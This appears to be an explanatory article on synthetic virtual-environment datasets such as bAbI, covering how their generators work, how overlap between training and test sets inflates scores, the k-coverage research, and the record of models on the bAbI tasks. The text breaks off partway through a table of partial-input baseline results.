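# Synthetic virtual-environment datasets for reasoning, and what their high scores show

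## What is a synthetic virtual-environment dataset, and what is it for?

A synthetic virtual-environment dataset is a collection of questions or commands about a small simulated world, with their correct answers. A computer program generates all of it, including the events in the world and the sentences that describe them. The world may contain a few people who walk between rooms, coloured blocks on a table, or an agent that moves around a grid. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use these datasets to train models and to test whether the models can reason, for example by tracking who is where or by combining two facts to reach a third. A model here is a program, usually a neural network, that learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

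*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) presented bAbI, the best-known of these collections, which has 20 question-answering tasks. The first task is to say where a person is after several people have moved about, and it is simple enough to show the whole process.

### How the program writes an example

The generator is the program that simulates the world and writes the examples. The world of bAbI has people, objects and places, each with a state (such as a person's location), and actions that change those states. A few constraints keep the events coherent, so nobody can drop an object they do not hold or pick up one that someone else has. The first task needs only one action, going somewhere. In the released files, which *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1* analyzes, four people (John, Mary, Sandra and Daniel) move between a bathroom, a bedroom, an office,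 a hallway, a kitchen and a garden.

The generator begins by picking a valid event at random, such as Mary going to the garden, and updates the world accordingly. According to *bAbI tasks*, the documentation of a rewritten version of the generator, a move to the kitchen is invalid if John is already there.

A template, which is a fixed sentence pattern with slots, then turns the event into English. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the event move(john,park) becomes "John moved to the park." The first task has five templates for its single action, so a person "went to", "went back to", "moved to", "journeyed to" or "travelled to" a place. The choice is random and has no significance, so a person can go "back" to a room in the first sentence that mentions them.

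After some events, the generator adds a question and looks up the answer in the true state of the simulated world, so nobody has to read the story to find it. The table shows a short story of this kind, with the simulator's record beside the text.

| Event in the simulator | Sentence in the story | Where Mary really is |
|---|---|---|
| move(mary, garden) | Mary went to the garden. | garden |
| move(daniel, office) | Daniel journeyed to the office. | garden |
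| move(mary, kitchen) | Mary travelled to the kitchen. | kitchen |
| move(john, garden) | John moved to the garden. | kitchen |
| question about Mary's location | Where is Mary? | answer: kitchen |

The model receives only the middle column and has to reply "kitchen". The answer depends on the sentence about Mary's trip to the kitchen, which is called the supporting fact. The generator records this sentence along with the answer. The other sentences are distractors, including one that gives a place Mary has since left. The stories in the released files are longer and have a question after every second sentence.

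The remaining tasks use more of the simulator. In the second task, people also pick up and drop things, and to answer a question such as "Where is the football?", the model must work out who has the football and then where that person is. Other tasks involve counting, negation, pronouns, the relative sizes of boxes, or the route from one room to another.

### Training sets, test sets and accuracy

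Researchers divide the examples into a training set and a test set. A training procedure uses the stories, questions and answers in the training set to adjust the model until its replies match the answers. Researchers hold back the test set during training, then give the model the test stories and questions without the answers. Accuracy is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly.

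bAbI is easy to score because every answer is one word or a short list of words, and is either right or wrong. Weston and colleagues used 1,000 questions per task for training and another 1,000 for testing, and counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. A larger release has 10,000 training examples per task and the same test set (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2015, *Towards Neural Network-based Reasoning*).

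The relation between the training and test sets determines what the accuracy can show. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), language researchers for decades required only that the training and test data be different, and they usually met this condition by splitting the available data at random. Someone with a generator can get the same effect by running it twice. A comment in a modified copy of the generating script, Facebook's *babi tasks* (2015), lists one random seed (the number that starts off a program's random choices) for the training data and another for the test data. With either method, both sets come from one process, with the same people, places, templates and probabilities, so the test is called an in-distribution test.

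In an out-of-distribution test, the examples differ from the training examples in some way that the researchers chose, such as having longer stories or questions that require a new mixture of skills. Tamari and colleagues, for instance, combined a bAbI task about following objects with one about pronouns, and asked questions that required both skills at once. The original bAbI has only in-distribution test sets.

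### From the blocks world to bAbI

Small simulated worlds are much older than these datasets. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1968 and 1970. The program conversed in typed English about a virtual box of blocks and pyramids. A user could tell it to stack two blocks, ask what supported the red cube, and ask why it had moved something. Winograd (1971) explained in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* that he chose so small a subject because he believed a computer cannot deal reasonably with language unless it understands what the conversation is about. A programmer could describe a table of toy objects completely.

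*Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes this "blocks world" and children's stories as the MIT laboratory's two main experimental settings. A year earlier, the laboratory's directors, Minsky and Papert (1970), had written in a funding request, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, that AI techniques did well on puzzles, games and other self-contained "toy" problems, but that programs hardly approached a small child's ability when a problem required an understanding of space, time or people's desires. In a 1991 interview, Winograd said that he had worked through SHRDLU's famous dialogue line by line, and that a question from outside the dialogue had only some probability of getting an answer.

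Winograd wrote SHRDLU's knowledge in by hand rather than having the program learn from examples. In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) say this approach fell out of use because programmers could not feasibly code everything that a larger world required. They proposed a return to simulation with machines that learn. Their world is a grid of cells with walls, water and objects such as apples, and the learning machine explores it entirely through text, as in an old text adventure game. A scripted teacher sets tasks and gives rewards. The first tasks are to repeat characters and words. Later the machine has to follow the command "move two times", and later still to find an apple by moving and looking repeatedly until one turns up.

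The bAbI tasks were developed around the same time as the proposal, and Joulin and Mikolov worked on both. Mikolov had outlined a preliminary version of the proposal in 2013, the first version of bAbI appeared in February 2015, and the full proposal followed in November. The two designs differ in how they test a machine. Mikolov and colleagues wanted no separate training phase. They would count how many new tasks a machine mastered in a fixed time, and would choose tasks considerably different from those its developers had seen, such as working with a teacher who speaks another language or running an errand that involves buying and selling. They objected to bAbI's conventional split into training and test data, and thought that good performance on held-out data could be the wrong goal for artificial tasks.

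Most later datasets still started from the conventional split. Several used pictures instead of stories. Kuhnle and Copestake (2017), in *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing*, list SHAPES, CLEVR, NLVR and their own ShapeWorld, which all pair abstract scenes of coloured objects with questions or statements. Others, such as gSCAN (2020), give a model written commands to carry out on a grid. Text adventure games also came to be used as environments, and in these the model's own actions change what happens next.

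### Why researchers use simulated worlds

Correct answers are expensive when people have to supply them. Nikolenko (2019), a researcher at a synthetic-data company, gives the example of image segmentation in the survey *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*. Someone must trace the outline of every object in a photograph. The outlines in one standard collection are visibly rough, and Nikolenko estimates that correcting them all by hand would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A computer-rendered scene comes with perfect outlines because the program that drew the objects has a record of where they are. Likewise, the program that generates a bAbI story has a record that Mary is in the kitchen. Once someone has written the generator, further examples cost almost nothing, and a one-line command prints a thousand for each bAbI task.

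The experimenter can also set the difficulty. In the *bAbI tasks* code, separate options set the number of steps in a route and how often a pronoun replaces a name. Weston and colleagues released their tasks in English, in Hindi, and in English with the words shuffled so that people cannot read it. A method should do about equally well on all three versions if it learns only from the examples, but not if it relies on outside knowledge of English.

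Another argument for synthetic datasets is that they avoid the habits of people who write questions. Kuhnle and Copestake discuss a popular dataset of crowdsourced questions about photographs. People rarely ask about things that are absent from a picture, so "yes" is usually the right answer to a question that begins "Do you see a". Similarly, "snow" is a fairly safe answer to a question about what covers the ground. Some systems therefore scored surprisingly well without seeing the pictures. Kuhnle and Copestake compare this to Clever Hans, an early 20th-century horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner. A generator that samples its scenes at random does not reproduce these habits, although its designer may build in other regularities, and Tamari and colleagues cite earlier criticism of bAbI for this.

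Weston and colleagues chose synthetic data mainly because it let them test one skill at a time. A question about a realistic story may require resolving pronouns, making deductions and using everyday knowledge all at once, so a wrong answer does not show which of these the model failed to do. They modelled bAbI on software testing, in which programmers write a separate small test for each function. The fourth task, for example, contains the questions "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?", which use the same words but have different answers. Their own model failed this task until they gave it information about word order.

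Such a diagnosis works only if the training set contains whatever knowledge the test requires. Smerity, in *Question answering on the Facebook bAbi dataset using recurrent neural networks*, a programmer's introduction to the tasks, presents this as an advantage because any failure is then due to the model rather than to missing data. That seems right, but successes become harder to interpret, because the more completely the training set covers the test, the less a model has to work out for itself.

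### What passing was supposed to mean

Weston and colleagues called the bAbI tasks prerequisites. A system that fails one of them will probably also fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning, but a system that passes all of them is not necessarily close to full reasoning. They added that a successful method should then be shown to work on real data, and that it should need few training examples. They accepted that a programmer might solve the tasks with hand-written rules, but said that this would miss the purpose, which was to test methods of learning. Kuhnle and Copestake similarly described artificial data in general as a benchmark "necessary, though not in itself sufficient" for genuine language understanding.

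Tamari and colleagues found that models that answered over 99% of the questions in the original tasks correctly did poorly when a question combined skills from separate tasks. Hupkes and colleagues draw the general lesson that a very high score on an in-distribution test does not imply robust generalisation. The proposal of Mikolov and colleagues contains one possible reason. If a task has only a small number of configurations (particular arrangements of everything the generator can vary), a look-up table that stores each input with its output can appear to have learned the task. So when a model scores 99% on stories from the generator that also produced its training set, what we can conclude depends on whether it learned to follow people from room to room or had already seen nearly everything the generator can produce, and on whether we can tell which.

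## How can a training set already contain what the test asks?

A generator with a small vocabulary can produce only a limited number of configurations. If researchers draw both training and test examples from it at random, some test examples will repeat training examples exactly. Others will be new arrangements of pieces from the training set.

### Exact repeats

Suppose that a generator has N equally likely configurations and that a researcher draws n training examples from it independently. One draw misses a given configuration with probability 1 − 1/N, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^n. A test example is simply one more draw. The expected share of test examples whose configuration is already in the training set is therefore

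1 − (1 − 1/N)^n, or about 1 − e^(−n/N).

If a generator picks every configuration with equal probability, about 63% of test examples will already be in the training set when there are as many training examples as configurations. The share rises to 86% with twice as many training examples as configurations, and to 95% with three times as many. With 1,000 configurations and 10,000 training examples, only about one test example in 22,000 would be new.

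Most generators produce some configurations more often than others. A simulator that picks actions at random will often send people from room to room but rarely have someone fetch an object, carry it through three rooms and hand it over. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) studies this general case, where the missing mass is the total probability of the configurations absent from a sample. If configuration i has probability p_i, the expected missing mass after n draws is the sum, over all configurations, of p_i(1 − p_i)^n. Subtracting it from 1 gives the expected share of new draws that exactly repeat a configuration in the sample.

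When some configurations are much more likely than others, the rare ones can take a very long time to appear in the training set. Suppose that one configuration out of 1,000 takes two thirds of all draws, and the other 999 share the remaining third equally. After 3,000 draws, about 12% of test examples are still new, compared with 5% if all configurations are equally likely. Berend and Kontorovich prove that, for N configurations and n training examples, the expected missing mass never exceeds N/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. To be sure of 99% expected coverage whatever the probabilities, a researcher would need about 37 training examples per configuration, compared with fewer than five if the probabilities are equal. But when n is no larger than N, equal probabilities leave the most unseen.

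A researcher often does not know the probabilities, or even the number of configurations. During their wartime work on the Enigma cipher, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the missing mass without knowing either. They divided the number of items that appear exactly once in the sample by n, the sample size. Removing one example from the training set leaves its configuration among the remaining examples unless that configuration appeared only once. The share of one-off examples therefore estimates how often the next draw will be new. If 80 of 1,000 training examples have a configuration that no other example shares, about 8% of test examples should be new.

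On average, this Good-Turing estimate is too high, but by no more than 1/n. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's worst-case mean squared error lies between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, which for 1,000 examples means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. The missing mass varies little from one random training set to the next. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies these ideas to the training data of language models, quotes a bound of e^(−ε²n) on the probability that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε or more. For 10,000 examples and an excess of three percentage points, the bound is about 1 in 8,000.

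These results assume independent draws. Five questions about one story are not independent, so counting stories rather than questions is safer for a dataset like bAbI.

### What coverage does to a score

Let c be the coverage of a test set, a the model's accuracy on the covered examples, and b its accuracy on the rest. Then

score = c·a + (1 − c)·b.

If coverage is 95%, a model that answers every covered question correctly and 20% of the others would score 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96. That would pass a bAbI task, for which Weston and colleagues set a threshold of 95%. Yet the model would fail four out of five uncovered questions, the only ones that could show whether it can handle anything new. With 50% coverage, the same model would score 60%.

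Estimating b from the overall score is risky when coverage is high. If the model makes no mistakes on covered questions, a score of 96% implies that b is 20% at 95% coverage but zero at 96% coverage, so a one-point error in the coverage estimate changes the conclusion. Scoring covered and uncovered questions separately is much better, although a test of 1,000 questions with 95% coverage has only 50 uncovered questions.

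The formula does not imply that the model looked up its answers, because a model that had learned to track people would also answer the covered questions correctly.

### How much of bAbI's first task does the training set cover?

Whether a training set already contains a test example depends on what counts as "the same" example. *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1* calculates that the first bAbI task has 120 possible sentences, made from four people, six places and five verb phrases (4 × 6 × 5). The dataset's metadata on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, lists 200 training stories and 200 test stories. Each story has ten sentences and five questions, so there are 1,000 training questions.

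Every question has one supporting fact, which must be one of the 120 sentences. If all are equally likely, the probability that a given sentence supports none of the 1,000 training questions is (119/120)^1000, or about 0.02%. This is slightly too low because one sentence can support two questions. In a sample story from the released files, "Daniel went back to the hallway" answers "Where is Daniel?" twice in succession. But even with only 800 separate supporting sentences, the probability would be just 0.12%. In practice, the training set pairs every sentence that can decide a test question with its correct answer.

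The 200 training stories, however, are a negligible fraction of all possible stories. Ten sentences with 120 possibilities each give 120^10 stories, or about 6 × 10^20. The rule that nobody may move to the room they are already in lowers this number somewhat, but the fraction is still negligible.

| What has to match | Number of possibilities | Expected share of test cases with a match in training |
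|---|---|---|
| Person and place in the supporting fact | 24 | practically 100% |
| Supporting fact, word for word | 120 | 99.98% |
| First two sentences of the story, word for word | about 14,000 | about 1.4% |
| All ten sentences, word for word | about 6 × 10^20 at most | practically 0% |

A training set can contain nearly every sentence in the test, including all the ones that matter, even though no complete test story appears in it. How much this overlap helps a particular model depends on which pieces the model can reuse.

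Weston and colleagues tested a memory network, which stores the sentences of a story and selects those that best match the question. During training, they also told it which sentence was the supporting fact. An extended version needed only 250 training questions to reach 95% accuracy. About 12% of the 120 sentences would not have served as a supporting fact in so few questions, and a model that failed on all of those would have scored below 90%. But practically all 24 combinations of person and place would have appeared. The network had probably learned that the choice of verb phrase makes no difference.

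However, covering the supporting facts is not enough to solve the task, because a person may move several times and the model must learn to use the latest mention. In the sample story, John goes to the hallway, the office, the garden and the bedroom, and the training set contains all four sentences, each with its location as the correct answer to another question. Weston and colleagues tried a simple classifier that pools short word sequences from all the sentences that share a word with the question, without tracking which came last. It reached 36% with 1,000 training questions. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads the story in order, reached 50%, and the memory network reached 100%. All three had practically complete sentence-level coverage.

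### Swapping pieces that behave alike

The units in the table above came from inspecting the task by hand. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the training data to determine which pieces are interchangeable. Its method applies to inputs that are fixed-length sequences of tokens (single symbols), followed by a one-token answer.

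Consider a small world with a hidden two-step rule. A person and a time of day determine a room, and the room and an object determine a colour. The model receives a person, a time and an object, and must give the colour of that object in the room where the person is. Nobody tells it about rooms. In symbols, the answer is f2(f1(x1, x2), x3), where x1 is the person, x2 the time, x3 the object, and f1(x1, x2) the room. Researchers call this a two-hop task. The training set has five examples:

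- Mary, morning, lamp: red
- Mary, morning, rug: blue
- John, evening, lamp: red
- John, evening, chair: green
- Sandra, noon, chair: green

"Mary, morning" and "John, evening" both appear with the lamp, and the answer is red both times. This is evidence that the two phrases are interchangeable. Since Mary's rug in the morning is blue, John's rug in the evening should be blue too. A learner can reach this answer without knowing that the two people were in the same room.

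Chang and colleagues make this precise with three definitions. Two pieces of input are functionally k-equivalent if the training set contains at least k pairs of examples that differ only in having one piece in place of the other, and the answers agree in every such pair. The substitution graph has a point for every possible input and a line between any two inputs that differ only by equivalent pieces. The k-coverage of a training set consists of all inputs that a path in this graph connects to a training example.

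In the small world, one shared context is enough when k = 1. "John, evening" and "Sandra, noon" are therefore equivalent too, because they agree about the chair. Mary and Sandra share no context, but a path runs between them through John. The five examples cover all nine combinations:

| | Lamp | Rug | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, morning | red (in training) | blue (in training) | green (swap with John) |
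| John, evening | red (in training) | blue (swap with Mary) | green (in training) |
| Sandra, noon | red (swap with John) | blue (swap with John, then Mary) | green (in training) |

A question about Daniel at noon would be outside coverage because no training example contains that piece. When k = 2, none of the swaps is valid, so coverage shrinks to the five training examples.

A higher k reduces errors caused by coincidence. For example, Sandra might really be in an office that happens to have a green chair and a white rug. With k = 1, two swaps would then lead to the wrong answer, blue. Requiring a second shared context would make this error less likely, and a single disagreement would rule the swap out.

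An ordinary random split cannot reveal this kind of overlap. The four combinations missing from the training set are all new as complete inputs, so a check for duplicates would not flag a test set made of them.

### An experiment with random tables

To test how closely real networks follow these limits, Chang and colleagues used a two-hop task with 50 tokens. They filled in the tables for f1 and f2 at random to remove regularities that a model might exploit, such as the order of two inputs making no difference. They made 70% of each table's entries available for training, which allowed about 61,000 different inputs, and drew training sets of various sizes from these. They then trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from random starting values, so the models had no earlier knowledge.

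The in-distribution test used new inputs whose two steps had each appeared in training as part of other inputs. With 5,000 training examples, about 8% of the available inputs, the 1-coverage already included every item in this test.

A rough calculation makes this less surprising. Each pair of first and second tokens available for training appears with about three of its 35 possible third tokens. Two pairs with the same hidden value therefore share a third token about one time in five. Each pair has about 34 others with its hidden value, so it can swap directly with around seven of them and reach the rest through further swaps. If a swap requires two shared third tokens, the average pair has less than one direct partner at this size, and it can no longer reach the rest through a chain of swaps.

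The networks needed much more evidence than the minimum. Chang and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 examples and sorted the test items by the highest k at which they were still covered. The model got items with many supporting contexts right early in training, but items with few lagged behind even after very long training. In separate, shorter runs, accuracy on the in-distribution test jumped from failure to complete success at around 20,000 examples, four times as many as 1-coverage required. Coverage is therefore better seen as an upper limit on what a model that works only by swapping can get right than as a prediction that the model will succeed.

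Accuracy on items outside coverage stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training lasted. This result shows little, because each of these items depended on at least one table entry that never appeared in training. The tables were random, so no learner could have worked out the missing entry. Chang and colleagues used these items as a control group. Their main evidence is the difference among the covered items, all of which a sufficiently good learner could have answered.

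The researchers also found that when two pairs of tokens led to the same hidden value, a successful model represented them by similar internal vectors. These vectors clustered more tightly for items with more supporting contexts, and items outside coverage did not form such clusters. The researchers then replaced an internal vector during processing with one from an input with a different hidden value. At certain positions, this changed the model's answer to match the new hidden value, so the clusters play a part in producing the answers.

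### How much data does full coverage take?

Chang and colleagues prove a theorem about the number of training examples needed to cover the whole in-distribution test. Let V be the number of tokens. For a two-hop task and a learner that requires k shared contexts, a random training set is large enough, with high probability, if its size is at least of the order of

V^(2.5 − 0.5/k),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. For k of 2 or more they also prove that, on some two-hop tasks, training sets between V² and this size will probably leave gaps.

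A short estimate gives the exponent. There are V² pairs of first and second tokens and V hidden values, so about V pairs lead to each value. If the training set contains a fraction p of all V³ inputs, two such pairs have about p²V third tokens in common. When this number is small, the probability of at least k common tokens is roughly (p²V)^k. To link all the pairs by swaps, each needs at least about one partner, so V·(p²V)^k must be at least 1, and p must be at least V^(−0.5 − 0.5/k). Multiplying by the V³ possible inputs gives the size in the theorem. The actual proof uses known results about when random graphs become connected.

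To test the theorem, Chang and colleagues varied the number of tokens from 50 to 200. For each number, they looked for the smallest training set that let a model score above 99% on the in-distribution test within 100 passes through the data after reaching 99% on the training set. The size of this set grew as the number of tokens raised to the power 2.26. The exponent stayed between 2.13 and 2.28 for GPT-2 models ranging from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the data requirement did not grow noticeably more slowly for larger models. Mamba, a network with a different design, also gave an exponent within the theoretical range. A task with three steps required faster growth in data, with an exponent of 2.58.

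With four times as many tokens, a two-hop task has 64 times as many possible inputs, but an exponent of 2.26 implies that full success takes only about 23 times as much training data. So the share of possible inputs needed for training falls as a simulated world grows. A designer may therefore be falsely reassured by an enormous number of possible configurations, when training on a small share of them is enough for a model to solve the rest.

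### When one input matters twice

Swapping works much less well if a token affects the answer in two ways, a problem Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity. In the small world of rooms and colours, suppose the time of day determines where people are and also changes how colours look, so that a red lamp appears orange in the evening. "Mary, morning" and "John, evening" may still lead to the same room, but no longer to the same answers, so Mary in the morning is interchangeable only with other people who are in that room in the morning.

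With 50 tokens and random tables, each person-time pair has very few partners that share both its time and its room, and about half of all pairs would have none available. The researchers accordingly found lower coverage than in the plain two-hop task at every comparable training set size. With 50,000 of the 61,000 available training examples, their models still did not fully solve the in-distribution test under standard training. Neither a model with 1.5 billion parameters nor Mamba did better.

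After 36,000 passes through the data, one model reached 96%, but its internal vectors formed a separate cluster for each combination of hidden value and second token, rather than one for each hidden value. In terms of the example, it had separate representations of "kitchen in the morning" and "kitchen in the evening", and none of the kitchen itself. Someone who saw only the 96% might well have concluded that the model had found the two-step rule.

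Chang and colleagues then trained models to write out the hidden value before the final answer, a simple form of chain-of-thought. These models needed much less data. The exponent for the three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three and five steps came to need similar amounts of data, presumably because writing out each step splits a long problem into several one-step problems. Path ambiguity remained a problem. Models improved on the ambiguous task but did not reach perfect accuracy under conditions that were sufficient for the plain two-hop task, and their representations still depended partly on the second token.

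### New combinations that do an old job

A training set can also cover a test when whole procedures in the two turn out to be the same. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind GPT-2 and most current language models) to apply a series of functions to a string of letters. One function sorts the letters, another keeps only the vowels, and another returns the most frequent letter. The test used the same functions in sequences that did not appear in training.

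Many of these new sequences produce the same results as one already in training. For example, if the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, removing the consonants before or after finding it makes no difference. Pruthi and colleagues grouped equivalent sequences into classes and varied how many classes the training and test sets shared. Models trained only on final answers scored 4% when the sets shared no classes and 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training.

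They got an even sharper contrast with random letter-for-letter substitutions, where almost no two sequences have the same overall effect. Accuracy on new sequences was zero. It became nearly perfect once the researchers padded the sequences with a function that does nothing, because "A, nothing, B" and "A, B, nothing" are different sequences with the same result. Pruthi and colleagues point out that Chang and colleagues compared pieces of input within one fixed task, whereas their own comparison is between tasks. They recommend counting a combination as unseen only if its overall effect is new. By that standard, holding out chosen combinations, as the command dataset SCAN does, guarantees a new test only if nothing in training has the same effect.

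The failure did not affect models trained on the result after each function. They remained nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, even without shared classes, because they had learned each function separately and could apply one after another.

### Correct answers outside coverage

Chang and colleagues emphasise that models can generalise in ways other than swapping, and they sketch two in a classification they call preliminary. A model may learn a property that holds for all inputs of a function, such as that the order of two inputs does not matter or that one input has no effect. It may also reuse one operation in several places. They meant to exclude both by using random tables with different functions for the two steps.

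In the bAbI stories, sentences about Daniel never affect where Mary is, and the rule of using the latest mention is the same for everyone. A model that learns these regularities can answer questions about stories that no chain of swaps would reach. The stories also vary in length, while k-coverage is defined only for inputs of a fixed length, so the results on random tables do not transfer directly to bAbI. Those results still show how far a model could get without learning such rules.

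Some recent experiments clearly demonstrate the reuse of an operation. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) generated 40,000 artificial facts of the same form as "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon" and "the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono". The training set contained all of these facts, along with two-step questions that combined 95% of them with one another. The other 5% appeared only as single facts. The test consisted of two-step questions about that 5%. A learner could work out the answers, unlike those for the uncovered items in the random-table experiment, because the training set contained every necessary fact.

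An ordinary transformer failed completely: it could find the intermediate person (John Lennon, in the example) but not take the second step. This is probably because a transformer processes its input in successive layers, each with its own parameters, so the later layers can't use a fact stored only in the early ones. Kohli and colleagues therefore ran the input through one set of four layers repeatedly, which made every fact available at every step. With two or more rounds, the models learned to answer the test questions, though only long after they had mastered new combinations of the other 95%. An ordinary transformer with eight separate layers never learned to answer them, even though it does as much computation as two rounds of four.

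Changing the training set, rather than the network's design, can also fix the problem. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) kept an ordinary GPT-2-like model but presented each individual fact a second time, with a meaningless placeholder in front that moved it to the position where the second step of a two-step question would use it. They added no new facts and no two-step questions about the held-out facts. Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose from near zero to 100%.

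The change worked only under certain conditions. When Venuto and Venuto repeated just the held-out facts in the new position, the model still failed, and when they left out some of the held-out facts, it succeeded only in part. Without two-step questions about the other facts, the model did not learn to combine facts at all. Whether the training set was enough for the test therefore depended on how it presented the facts as well as which facts it contained.

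## What did near-perfect scores on the bAbI stories measure?

The best model that Weston and colleagues tried passed 16 of the 20 bAbI tasks. By the end of 2016 a neural network had passed all 20, and by 2020 the best average score was above 99.5%. These models were very good at predicting the answers produced by one generator. Later experiments tested how much of that success carried over to other questions about the same small world.

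### How models came to pass every task

The memory network passed 16 tasks, with the help of supporting facts marked in its training data. It averaged 93% with 1,000 training questions per task, and failed on counting, lists, the relative positions of shapes and route finding. An LSTM trained with the answers but no marked facts averaged 49% and passed no tasks. Weston and colleagues left open the challenge of finding a general method that solves the tasks from the answers alone, with at most 1,000 training questions for each.

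Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, trained a network without marked supporting facts. The network compares the question with every sentence in the story and gives more weight to closer matches. It adds a weighted mixture of the sentences to its representation of the question, then repeats the comparison. For a question about the football, the first round can pick out the sentence in which Mary takes the football, and the second can pick out her latest move. With 10,000 training questions per task, its average error was 4.2%, compared with 3.2% for a network that learned from marked supporting facts.

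*Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) introduced EntNet, the first model to pass every task, meaning that its error was no more than 5% on each. EntNet has 20 memory slots, and each sentence changes only the slots it matches. When Mary picks up a ball, a well-trained network should update one slot for Mary and one for the ball, and when she walks to the garden it should update both again. The table compares EntNet with earlier models, including the Neural Turing Machine and the Differentiable Neural Computer, which both learn to read from and write to a separate memory.

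| Model | Training questions per task | Tasks failed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1,000 | 20 | 51% |
| Memory network with marked supporting facts | 1,000 | 4 | 7% |
| Neural Turing Machine | 10,000 | 16 | 20.1% |
| End-to-end memory network | 10,000 | 3 | 4.2% |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 10,000 | 2 | 3.8% |
| EntNet | 10,000 | 0 | 0.5% |
| EntNet | 1,000 | 15 | 29.6% |

EntNet's success depended on the larger training set. With 1,000 questions instead, its error rose from 2% to 90% on route finding and from zero to 58% on basic deduction. It also did worse at that size than the end-to-end memory network, which failed 11 tasks. Henaff and colleagues pointed out that most of the recent work had moved to the larger set and that the original challenge remained open.

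The published scores also came from the best of several attempts. Henaff and colleagues trained EntNet ten times on each task from different random starting values and kept the run that did best on a validation set, a part of the data set aside for such choices. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) calls comparisons of best runs noisy and gives averages as well. The Differentiable Neural Computer had an error of 3.8% in its best run but 12.8% on average. The training procedure also affected the scores. Sukhbaatar and colleagues reduced their network's error on the induction task from 54% to 2% by simplifying the network for the first part of training. The data were the same both times, so coverage cannot explain the improvement.

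By 2020 even the average run was nearly perfect. *Self-Attentive Associative Memory* (2020) introduced STM, a model with one memory for items and another for the relations between them. Its average error over ten runs was 0.39%, and nine of the runs passed every task. *MEMO* (2020) described another model that passed all 20 tasks. Researchers kept using the tasks to compare designs. *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* (2023) still called them challenging, and reported an average error of 27% for an ordinary LSTM trained on 10,000 questions per task. Other networks learned the tasks almost perfectly from the same training set, so the scores did distinguish better learning methods from worse ones.

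### A solution written by hand

*Reasoning in Vector Space* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2015) answered nearly every bAbI question a year before EntNet, without training a network on the answers. Lee and colleagues designed the reasoning themselves and used the training data only to collect the names of people, objects, places and actions, and to identify the form of the answers.

Their method represents each person, object and place by a vector, a list of numbers, of length 1. It treats most sentences as statements that one thing belongs to another. Let f, m and g be the column vectors for the football, Mary and the garden. "Mary got the football" becomes the matrix f mᵀ, because the football now belongs to Mary, and "Mary travelled to the garden" becomes m gᵀ. Multiplying the two gives

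(f mᵀ)(m gᵀ) = f (mᵀm) gᵀ = f gᵀ,

since mᵀm = 1 for a vector of length 1. The result is the matrix for "the football is in the garden". To find Mary herself, the program multiplies each stored statement by mᵀ. Statements about other people nearly vanish, and the program uses the most recent one that does not.

Lee and colleagues scored 100% on 18 tasks, 99.8% on the task about giving and 99.5% on induction. They traced the remaining errors to the dataset. In two test stories about giving, the dataset's answer is wrong because it doesn't reflect the latest change of owner. In an induction story, two lions are green and one is yellow, and the expected answer for a fourth lion's colour is green, although the most recent evidence suggests yellow.

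The same chaining rule handles food chains, the sizes of containers and people's reasons for going places. Only route finding and the relative positions of shapes require several relations at once, such as north and east. The memory network of Weston and colleagues had done worst on these tasks. Passing the 20 tasks is therefore weaker evidence than passing 20 independent tests. Lee and colleagues warned that it could be dangerous to judge a network's capacity by bAbI alone.

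Weston and colleagues had said that hand-written solutions would miss the purpose of the tasks, and such a solution does not reveal how a trained network gets its answers. It does show how little language the tasks involve. Most stories draw on no more than about four people, objects, places or actions, and a standard parser analysed every sentence correctly.

### Answering without the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested whether a model needed both the story and the question. They used partial-input baselines, which are models that receive only part of each example. They removed the question's information by pairing each story and its correct answer with a random question, and removed the story's information by scrambling the stories. They then trained a key-value memory network, a descendant of the end-to-end memory network,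 on each version of the data.

The story-only models scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. The table shows some of the most revealing results.

| Task | Full input | Story only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one supporting fact | 100% | 53% | 18% |
| 2: two supporting facts | 100% | 86% | 17% |
| 7: counting | 94% | 85% | 48% |
| 13: pronouns for two people | 94% | 94% | 18% |
| 18: sizes | 93% | 53% | 91% |
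| 20: motives | 100% | 100% | 70% |

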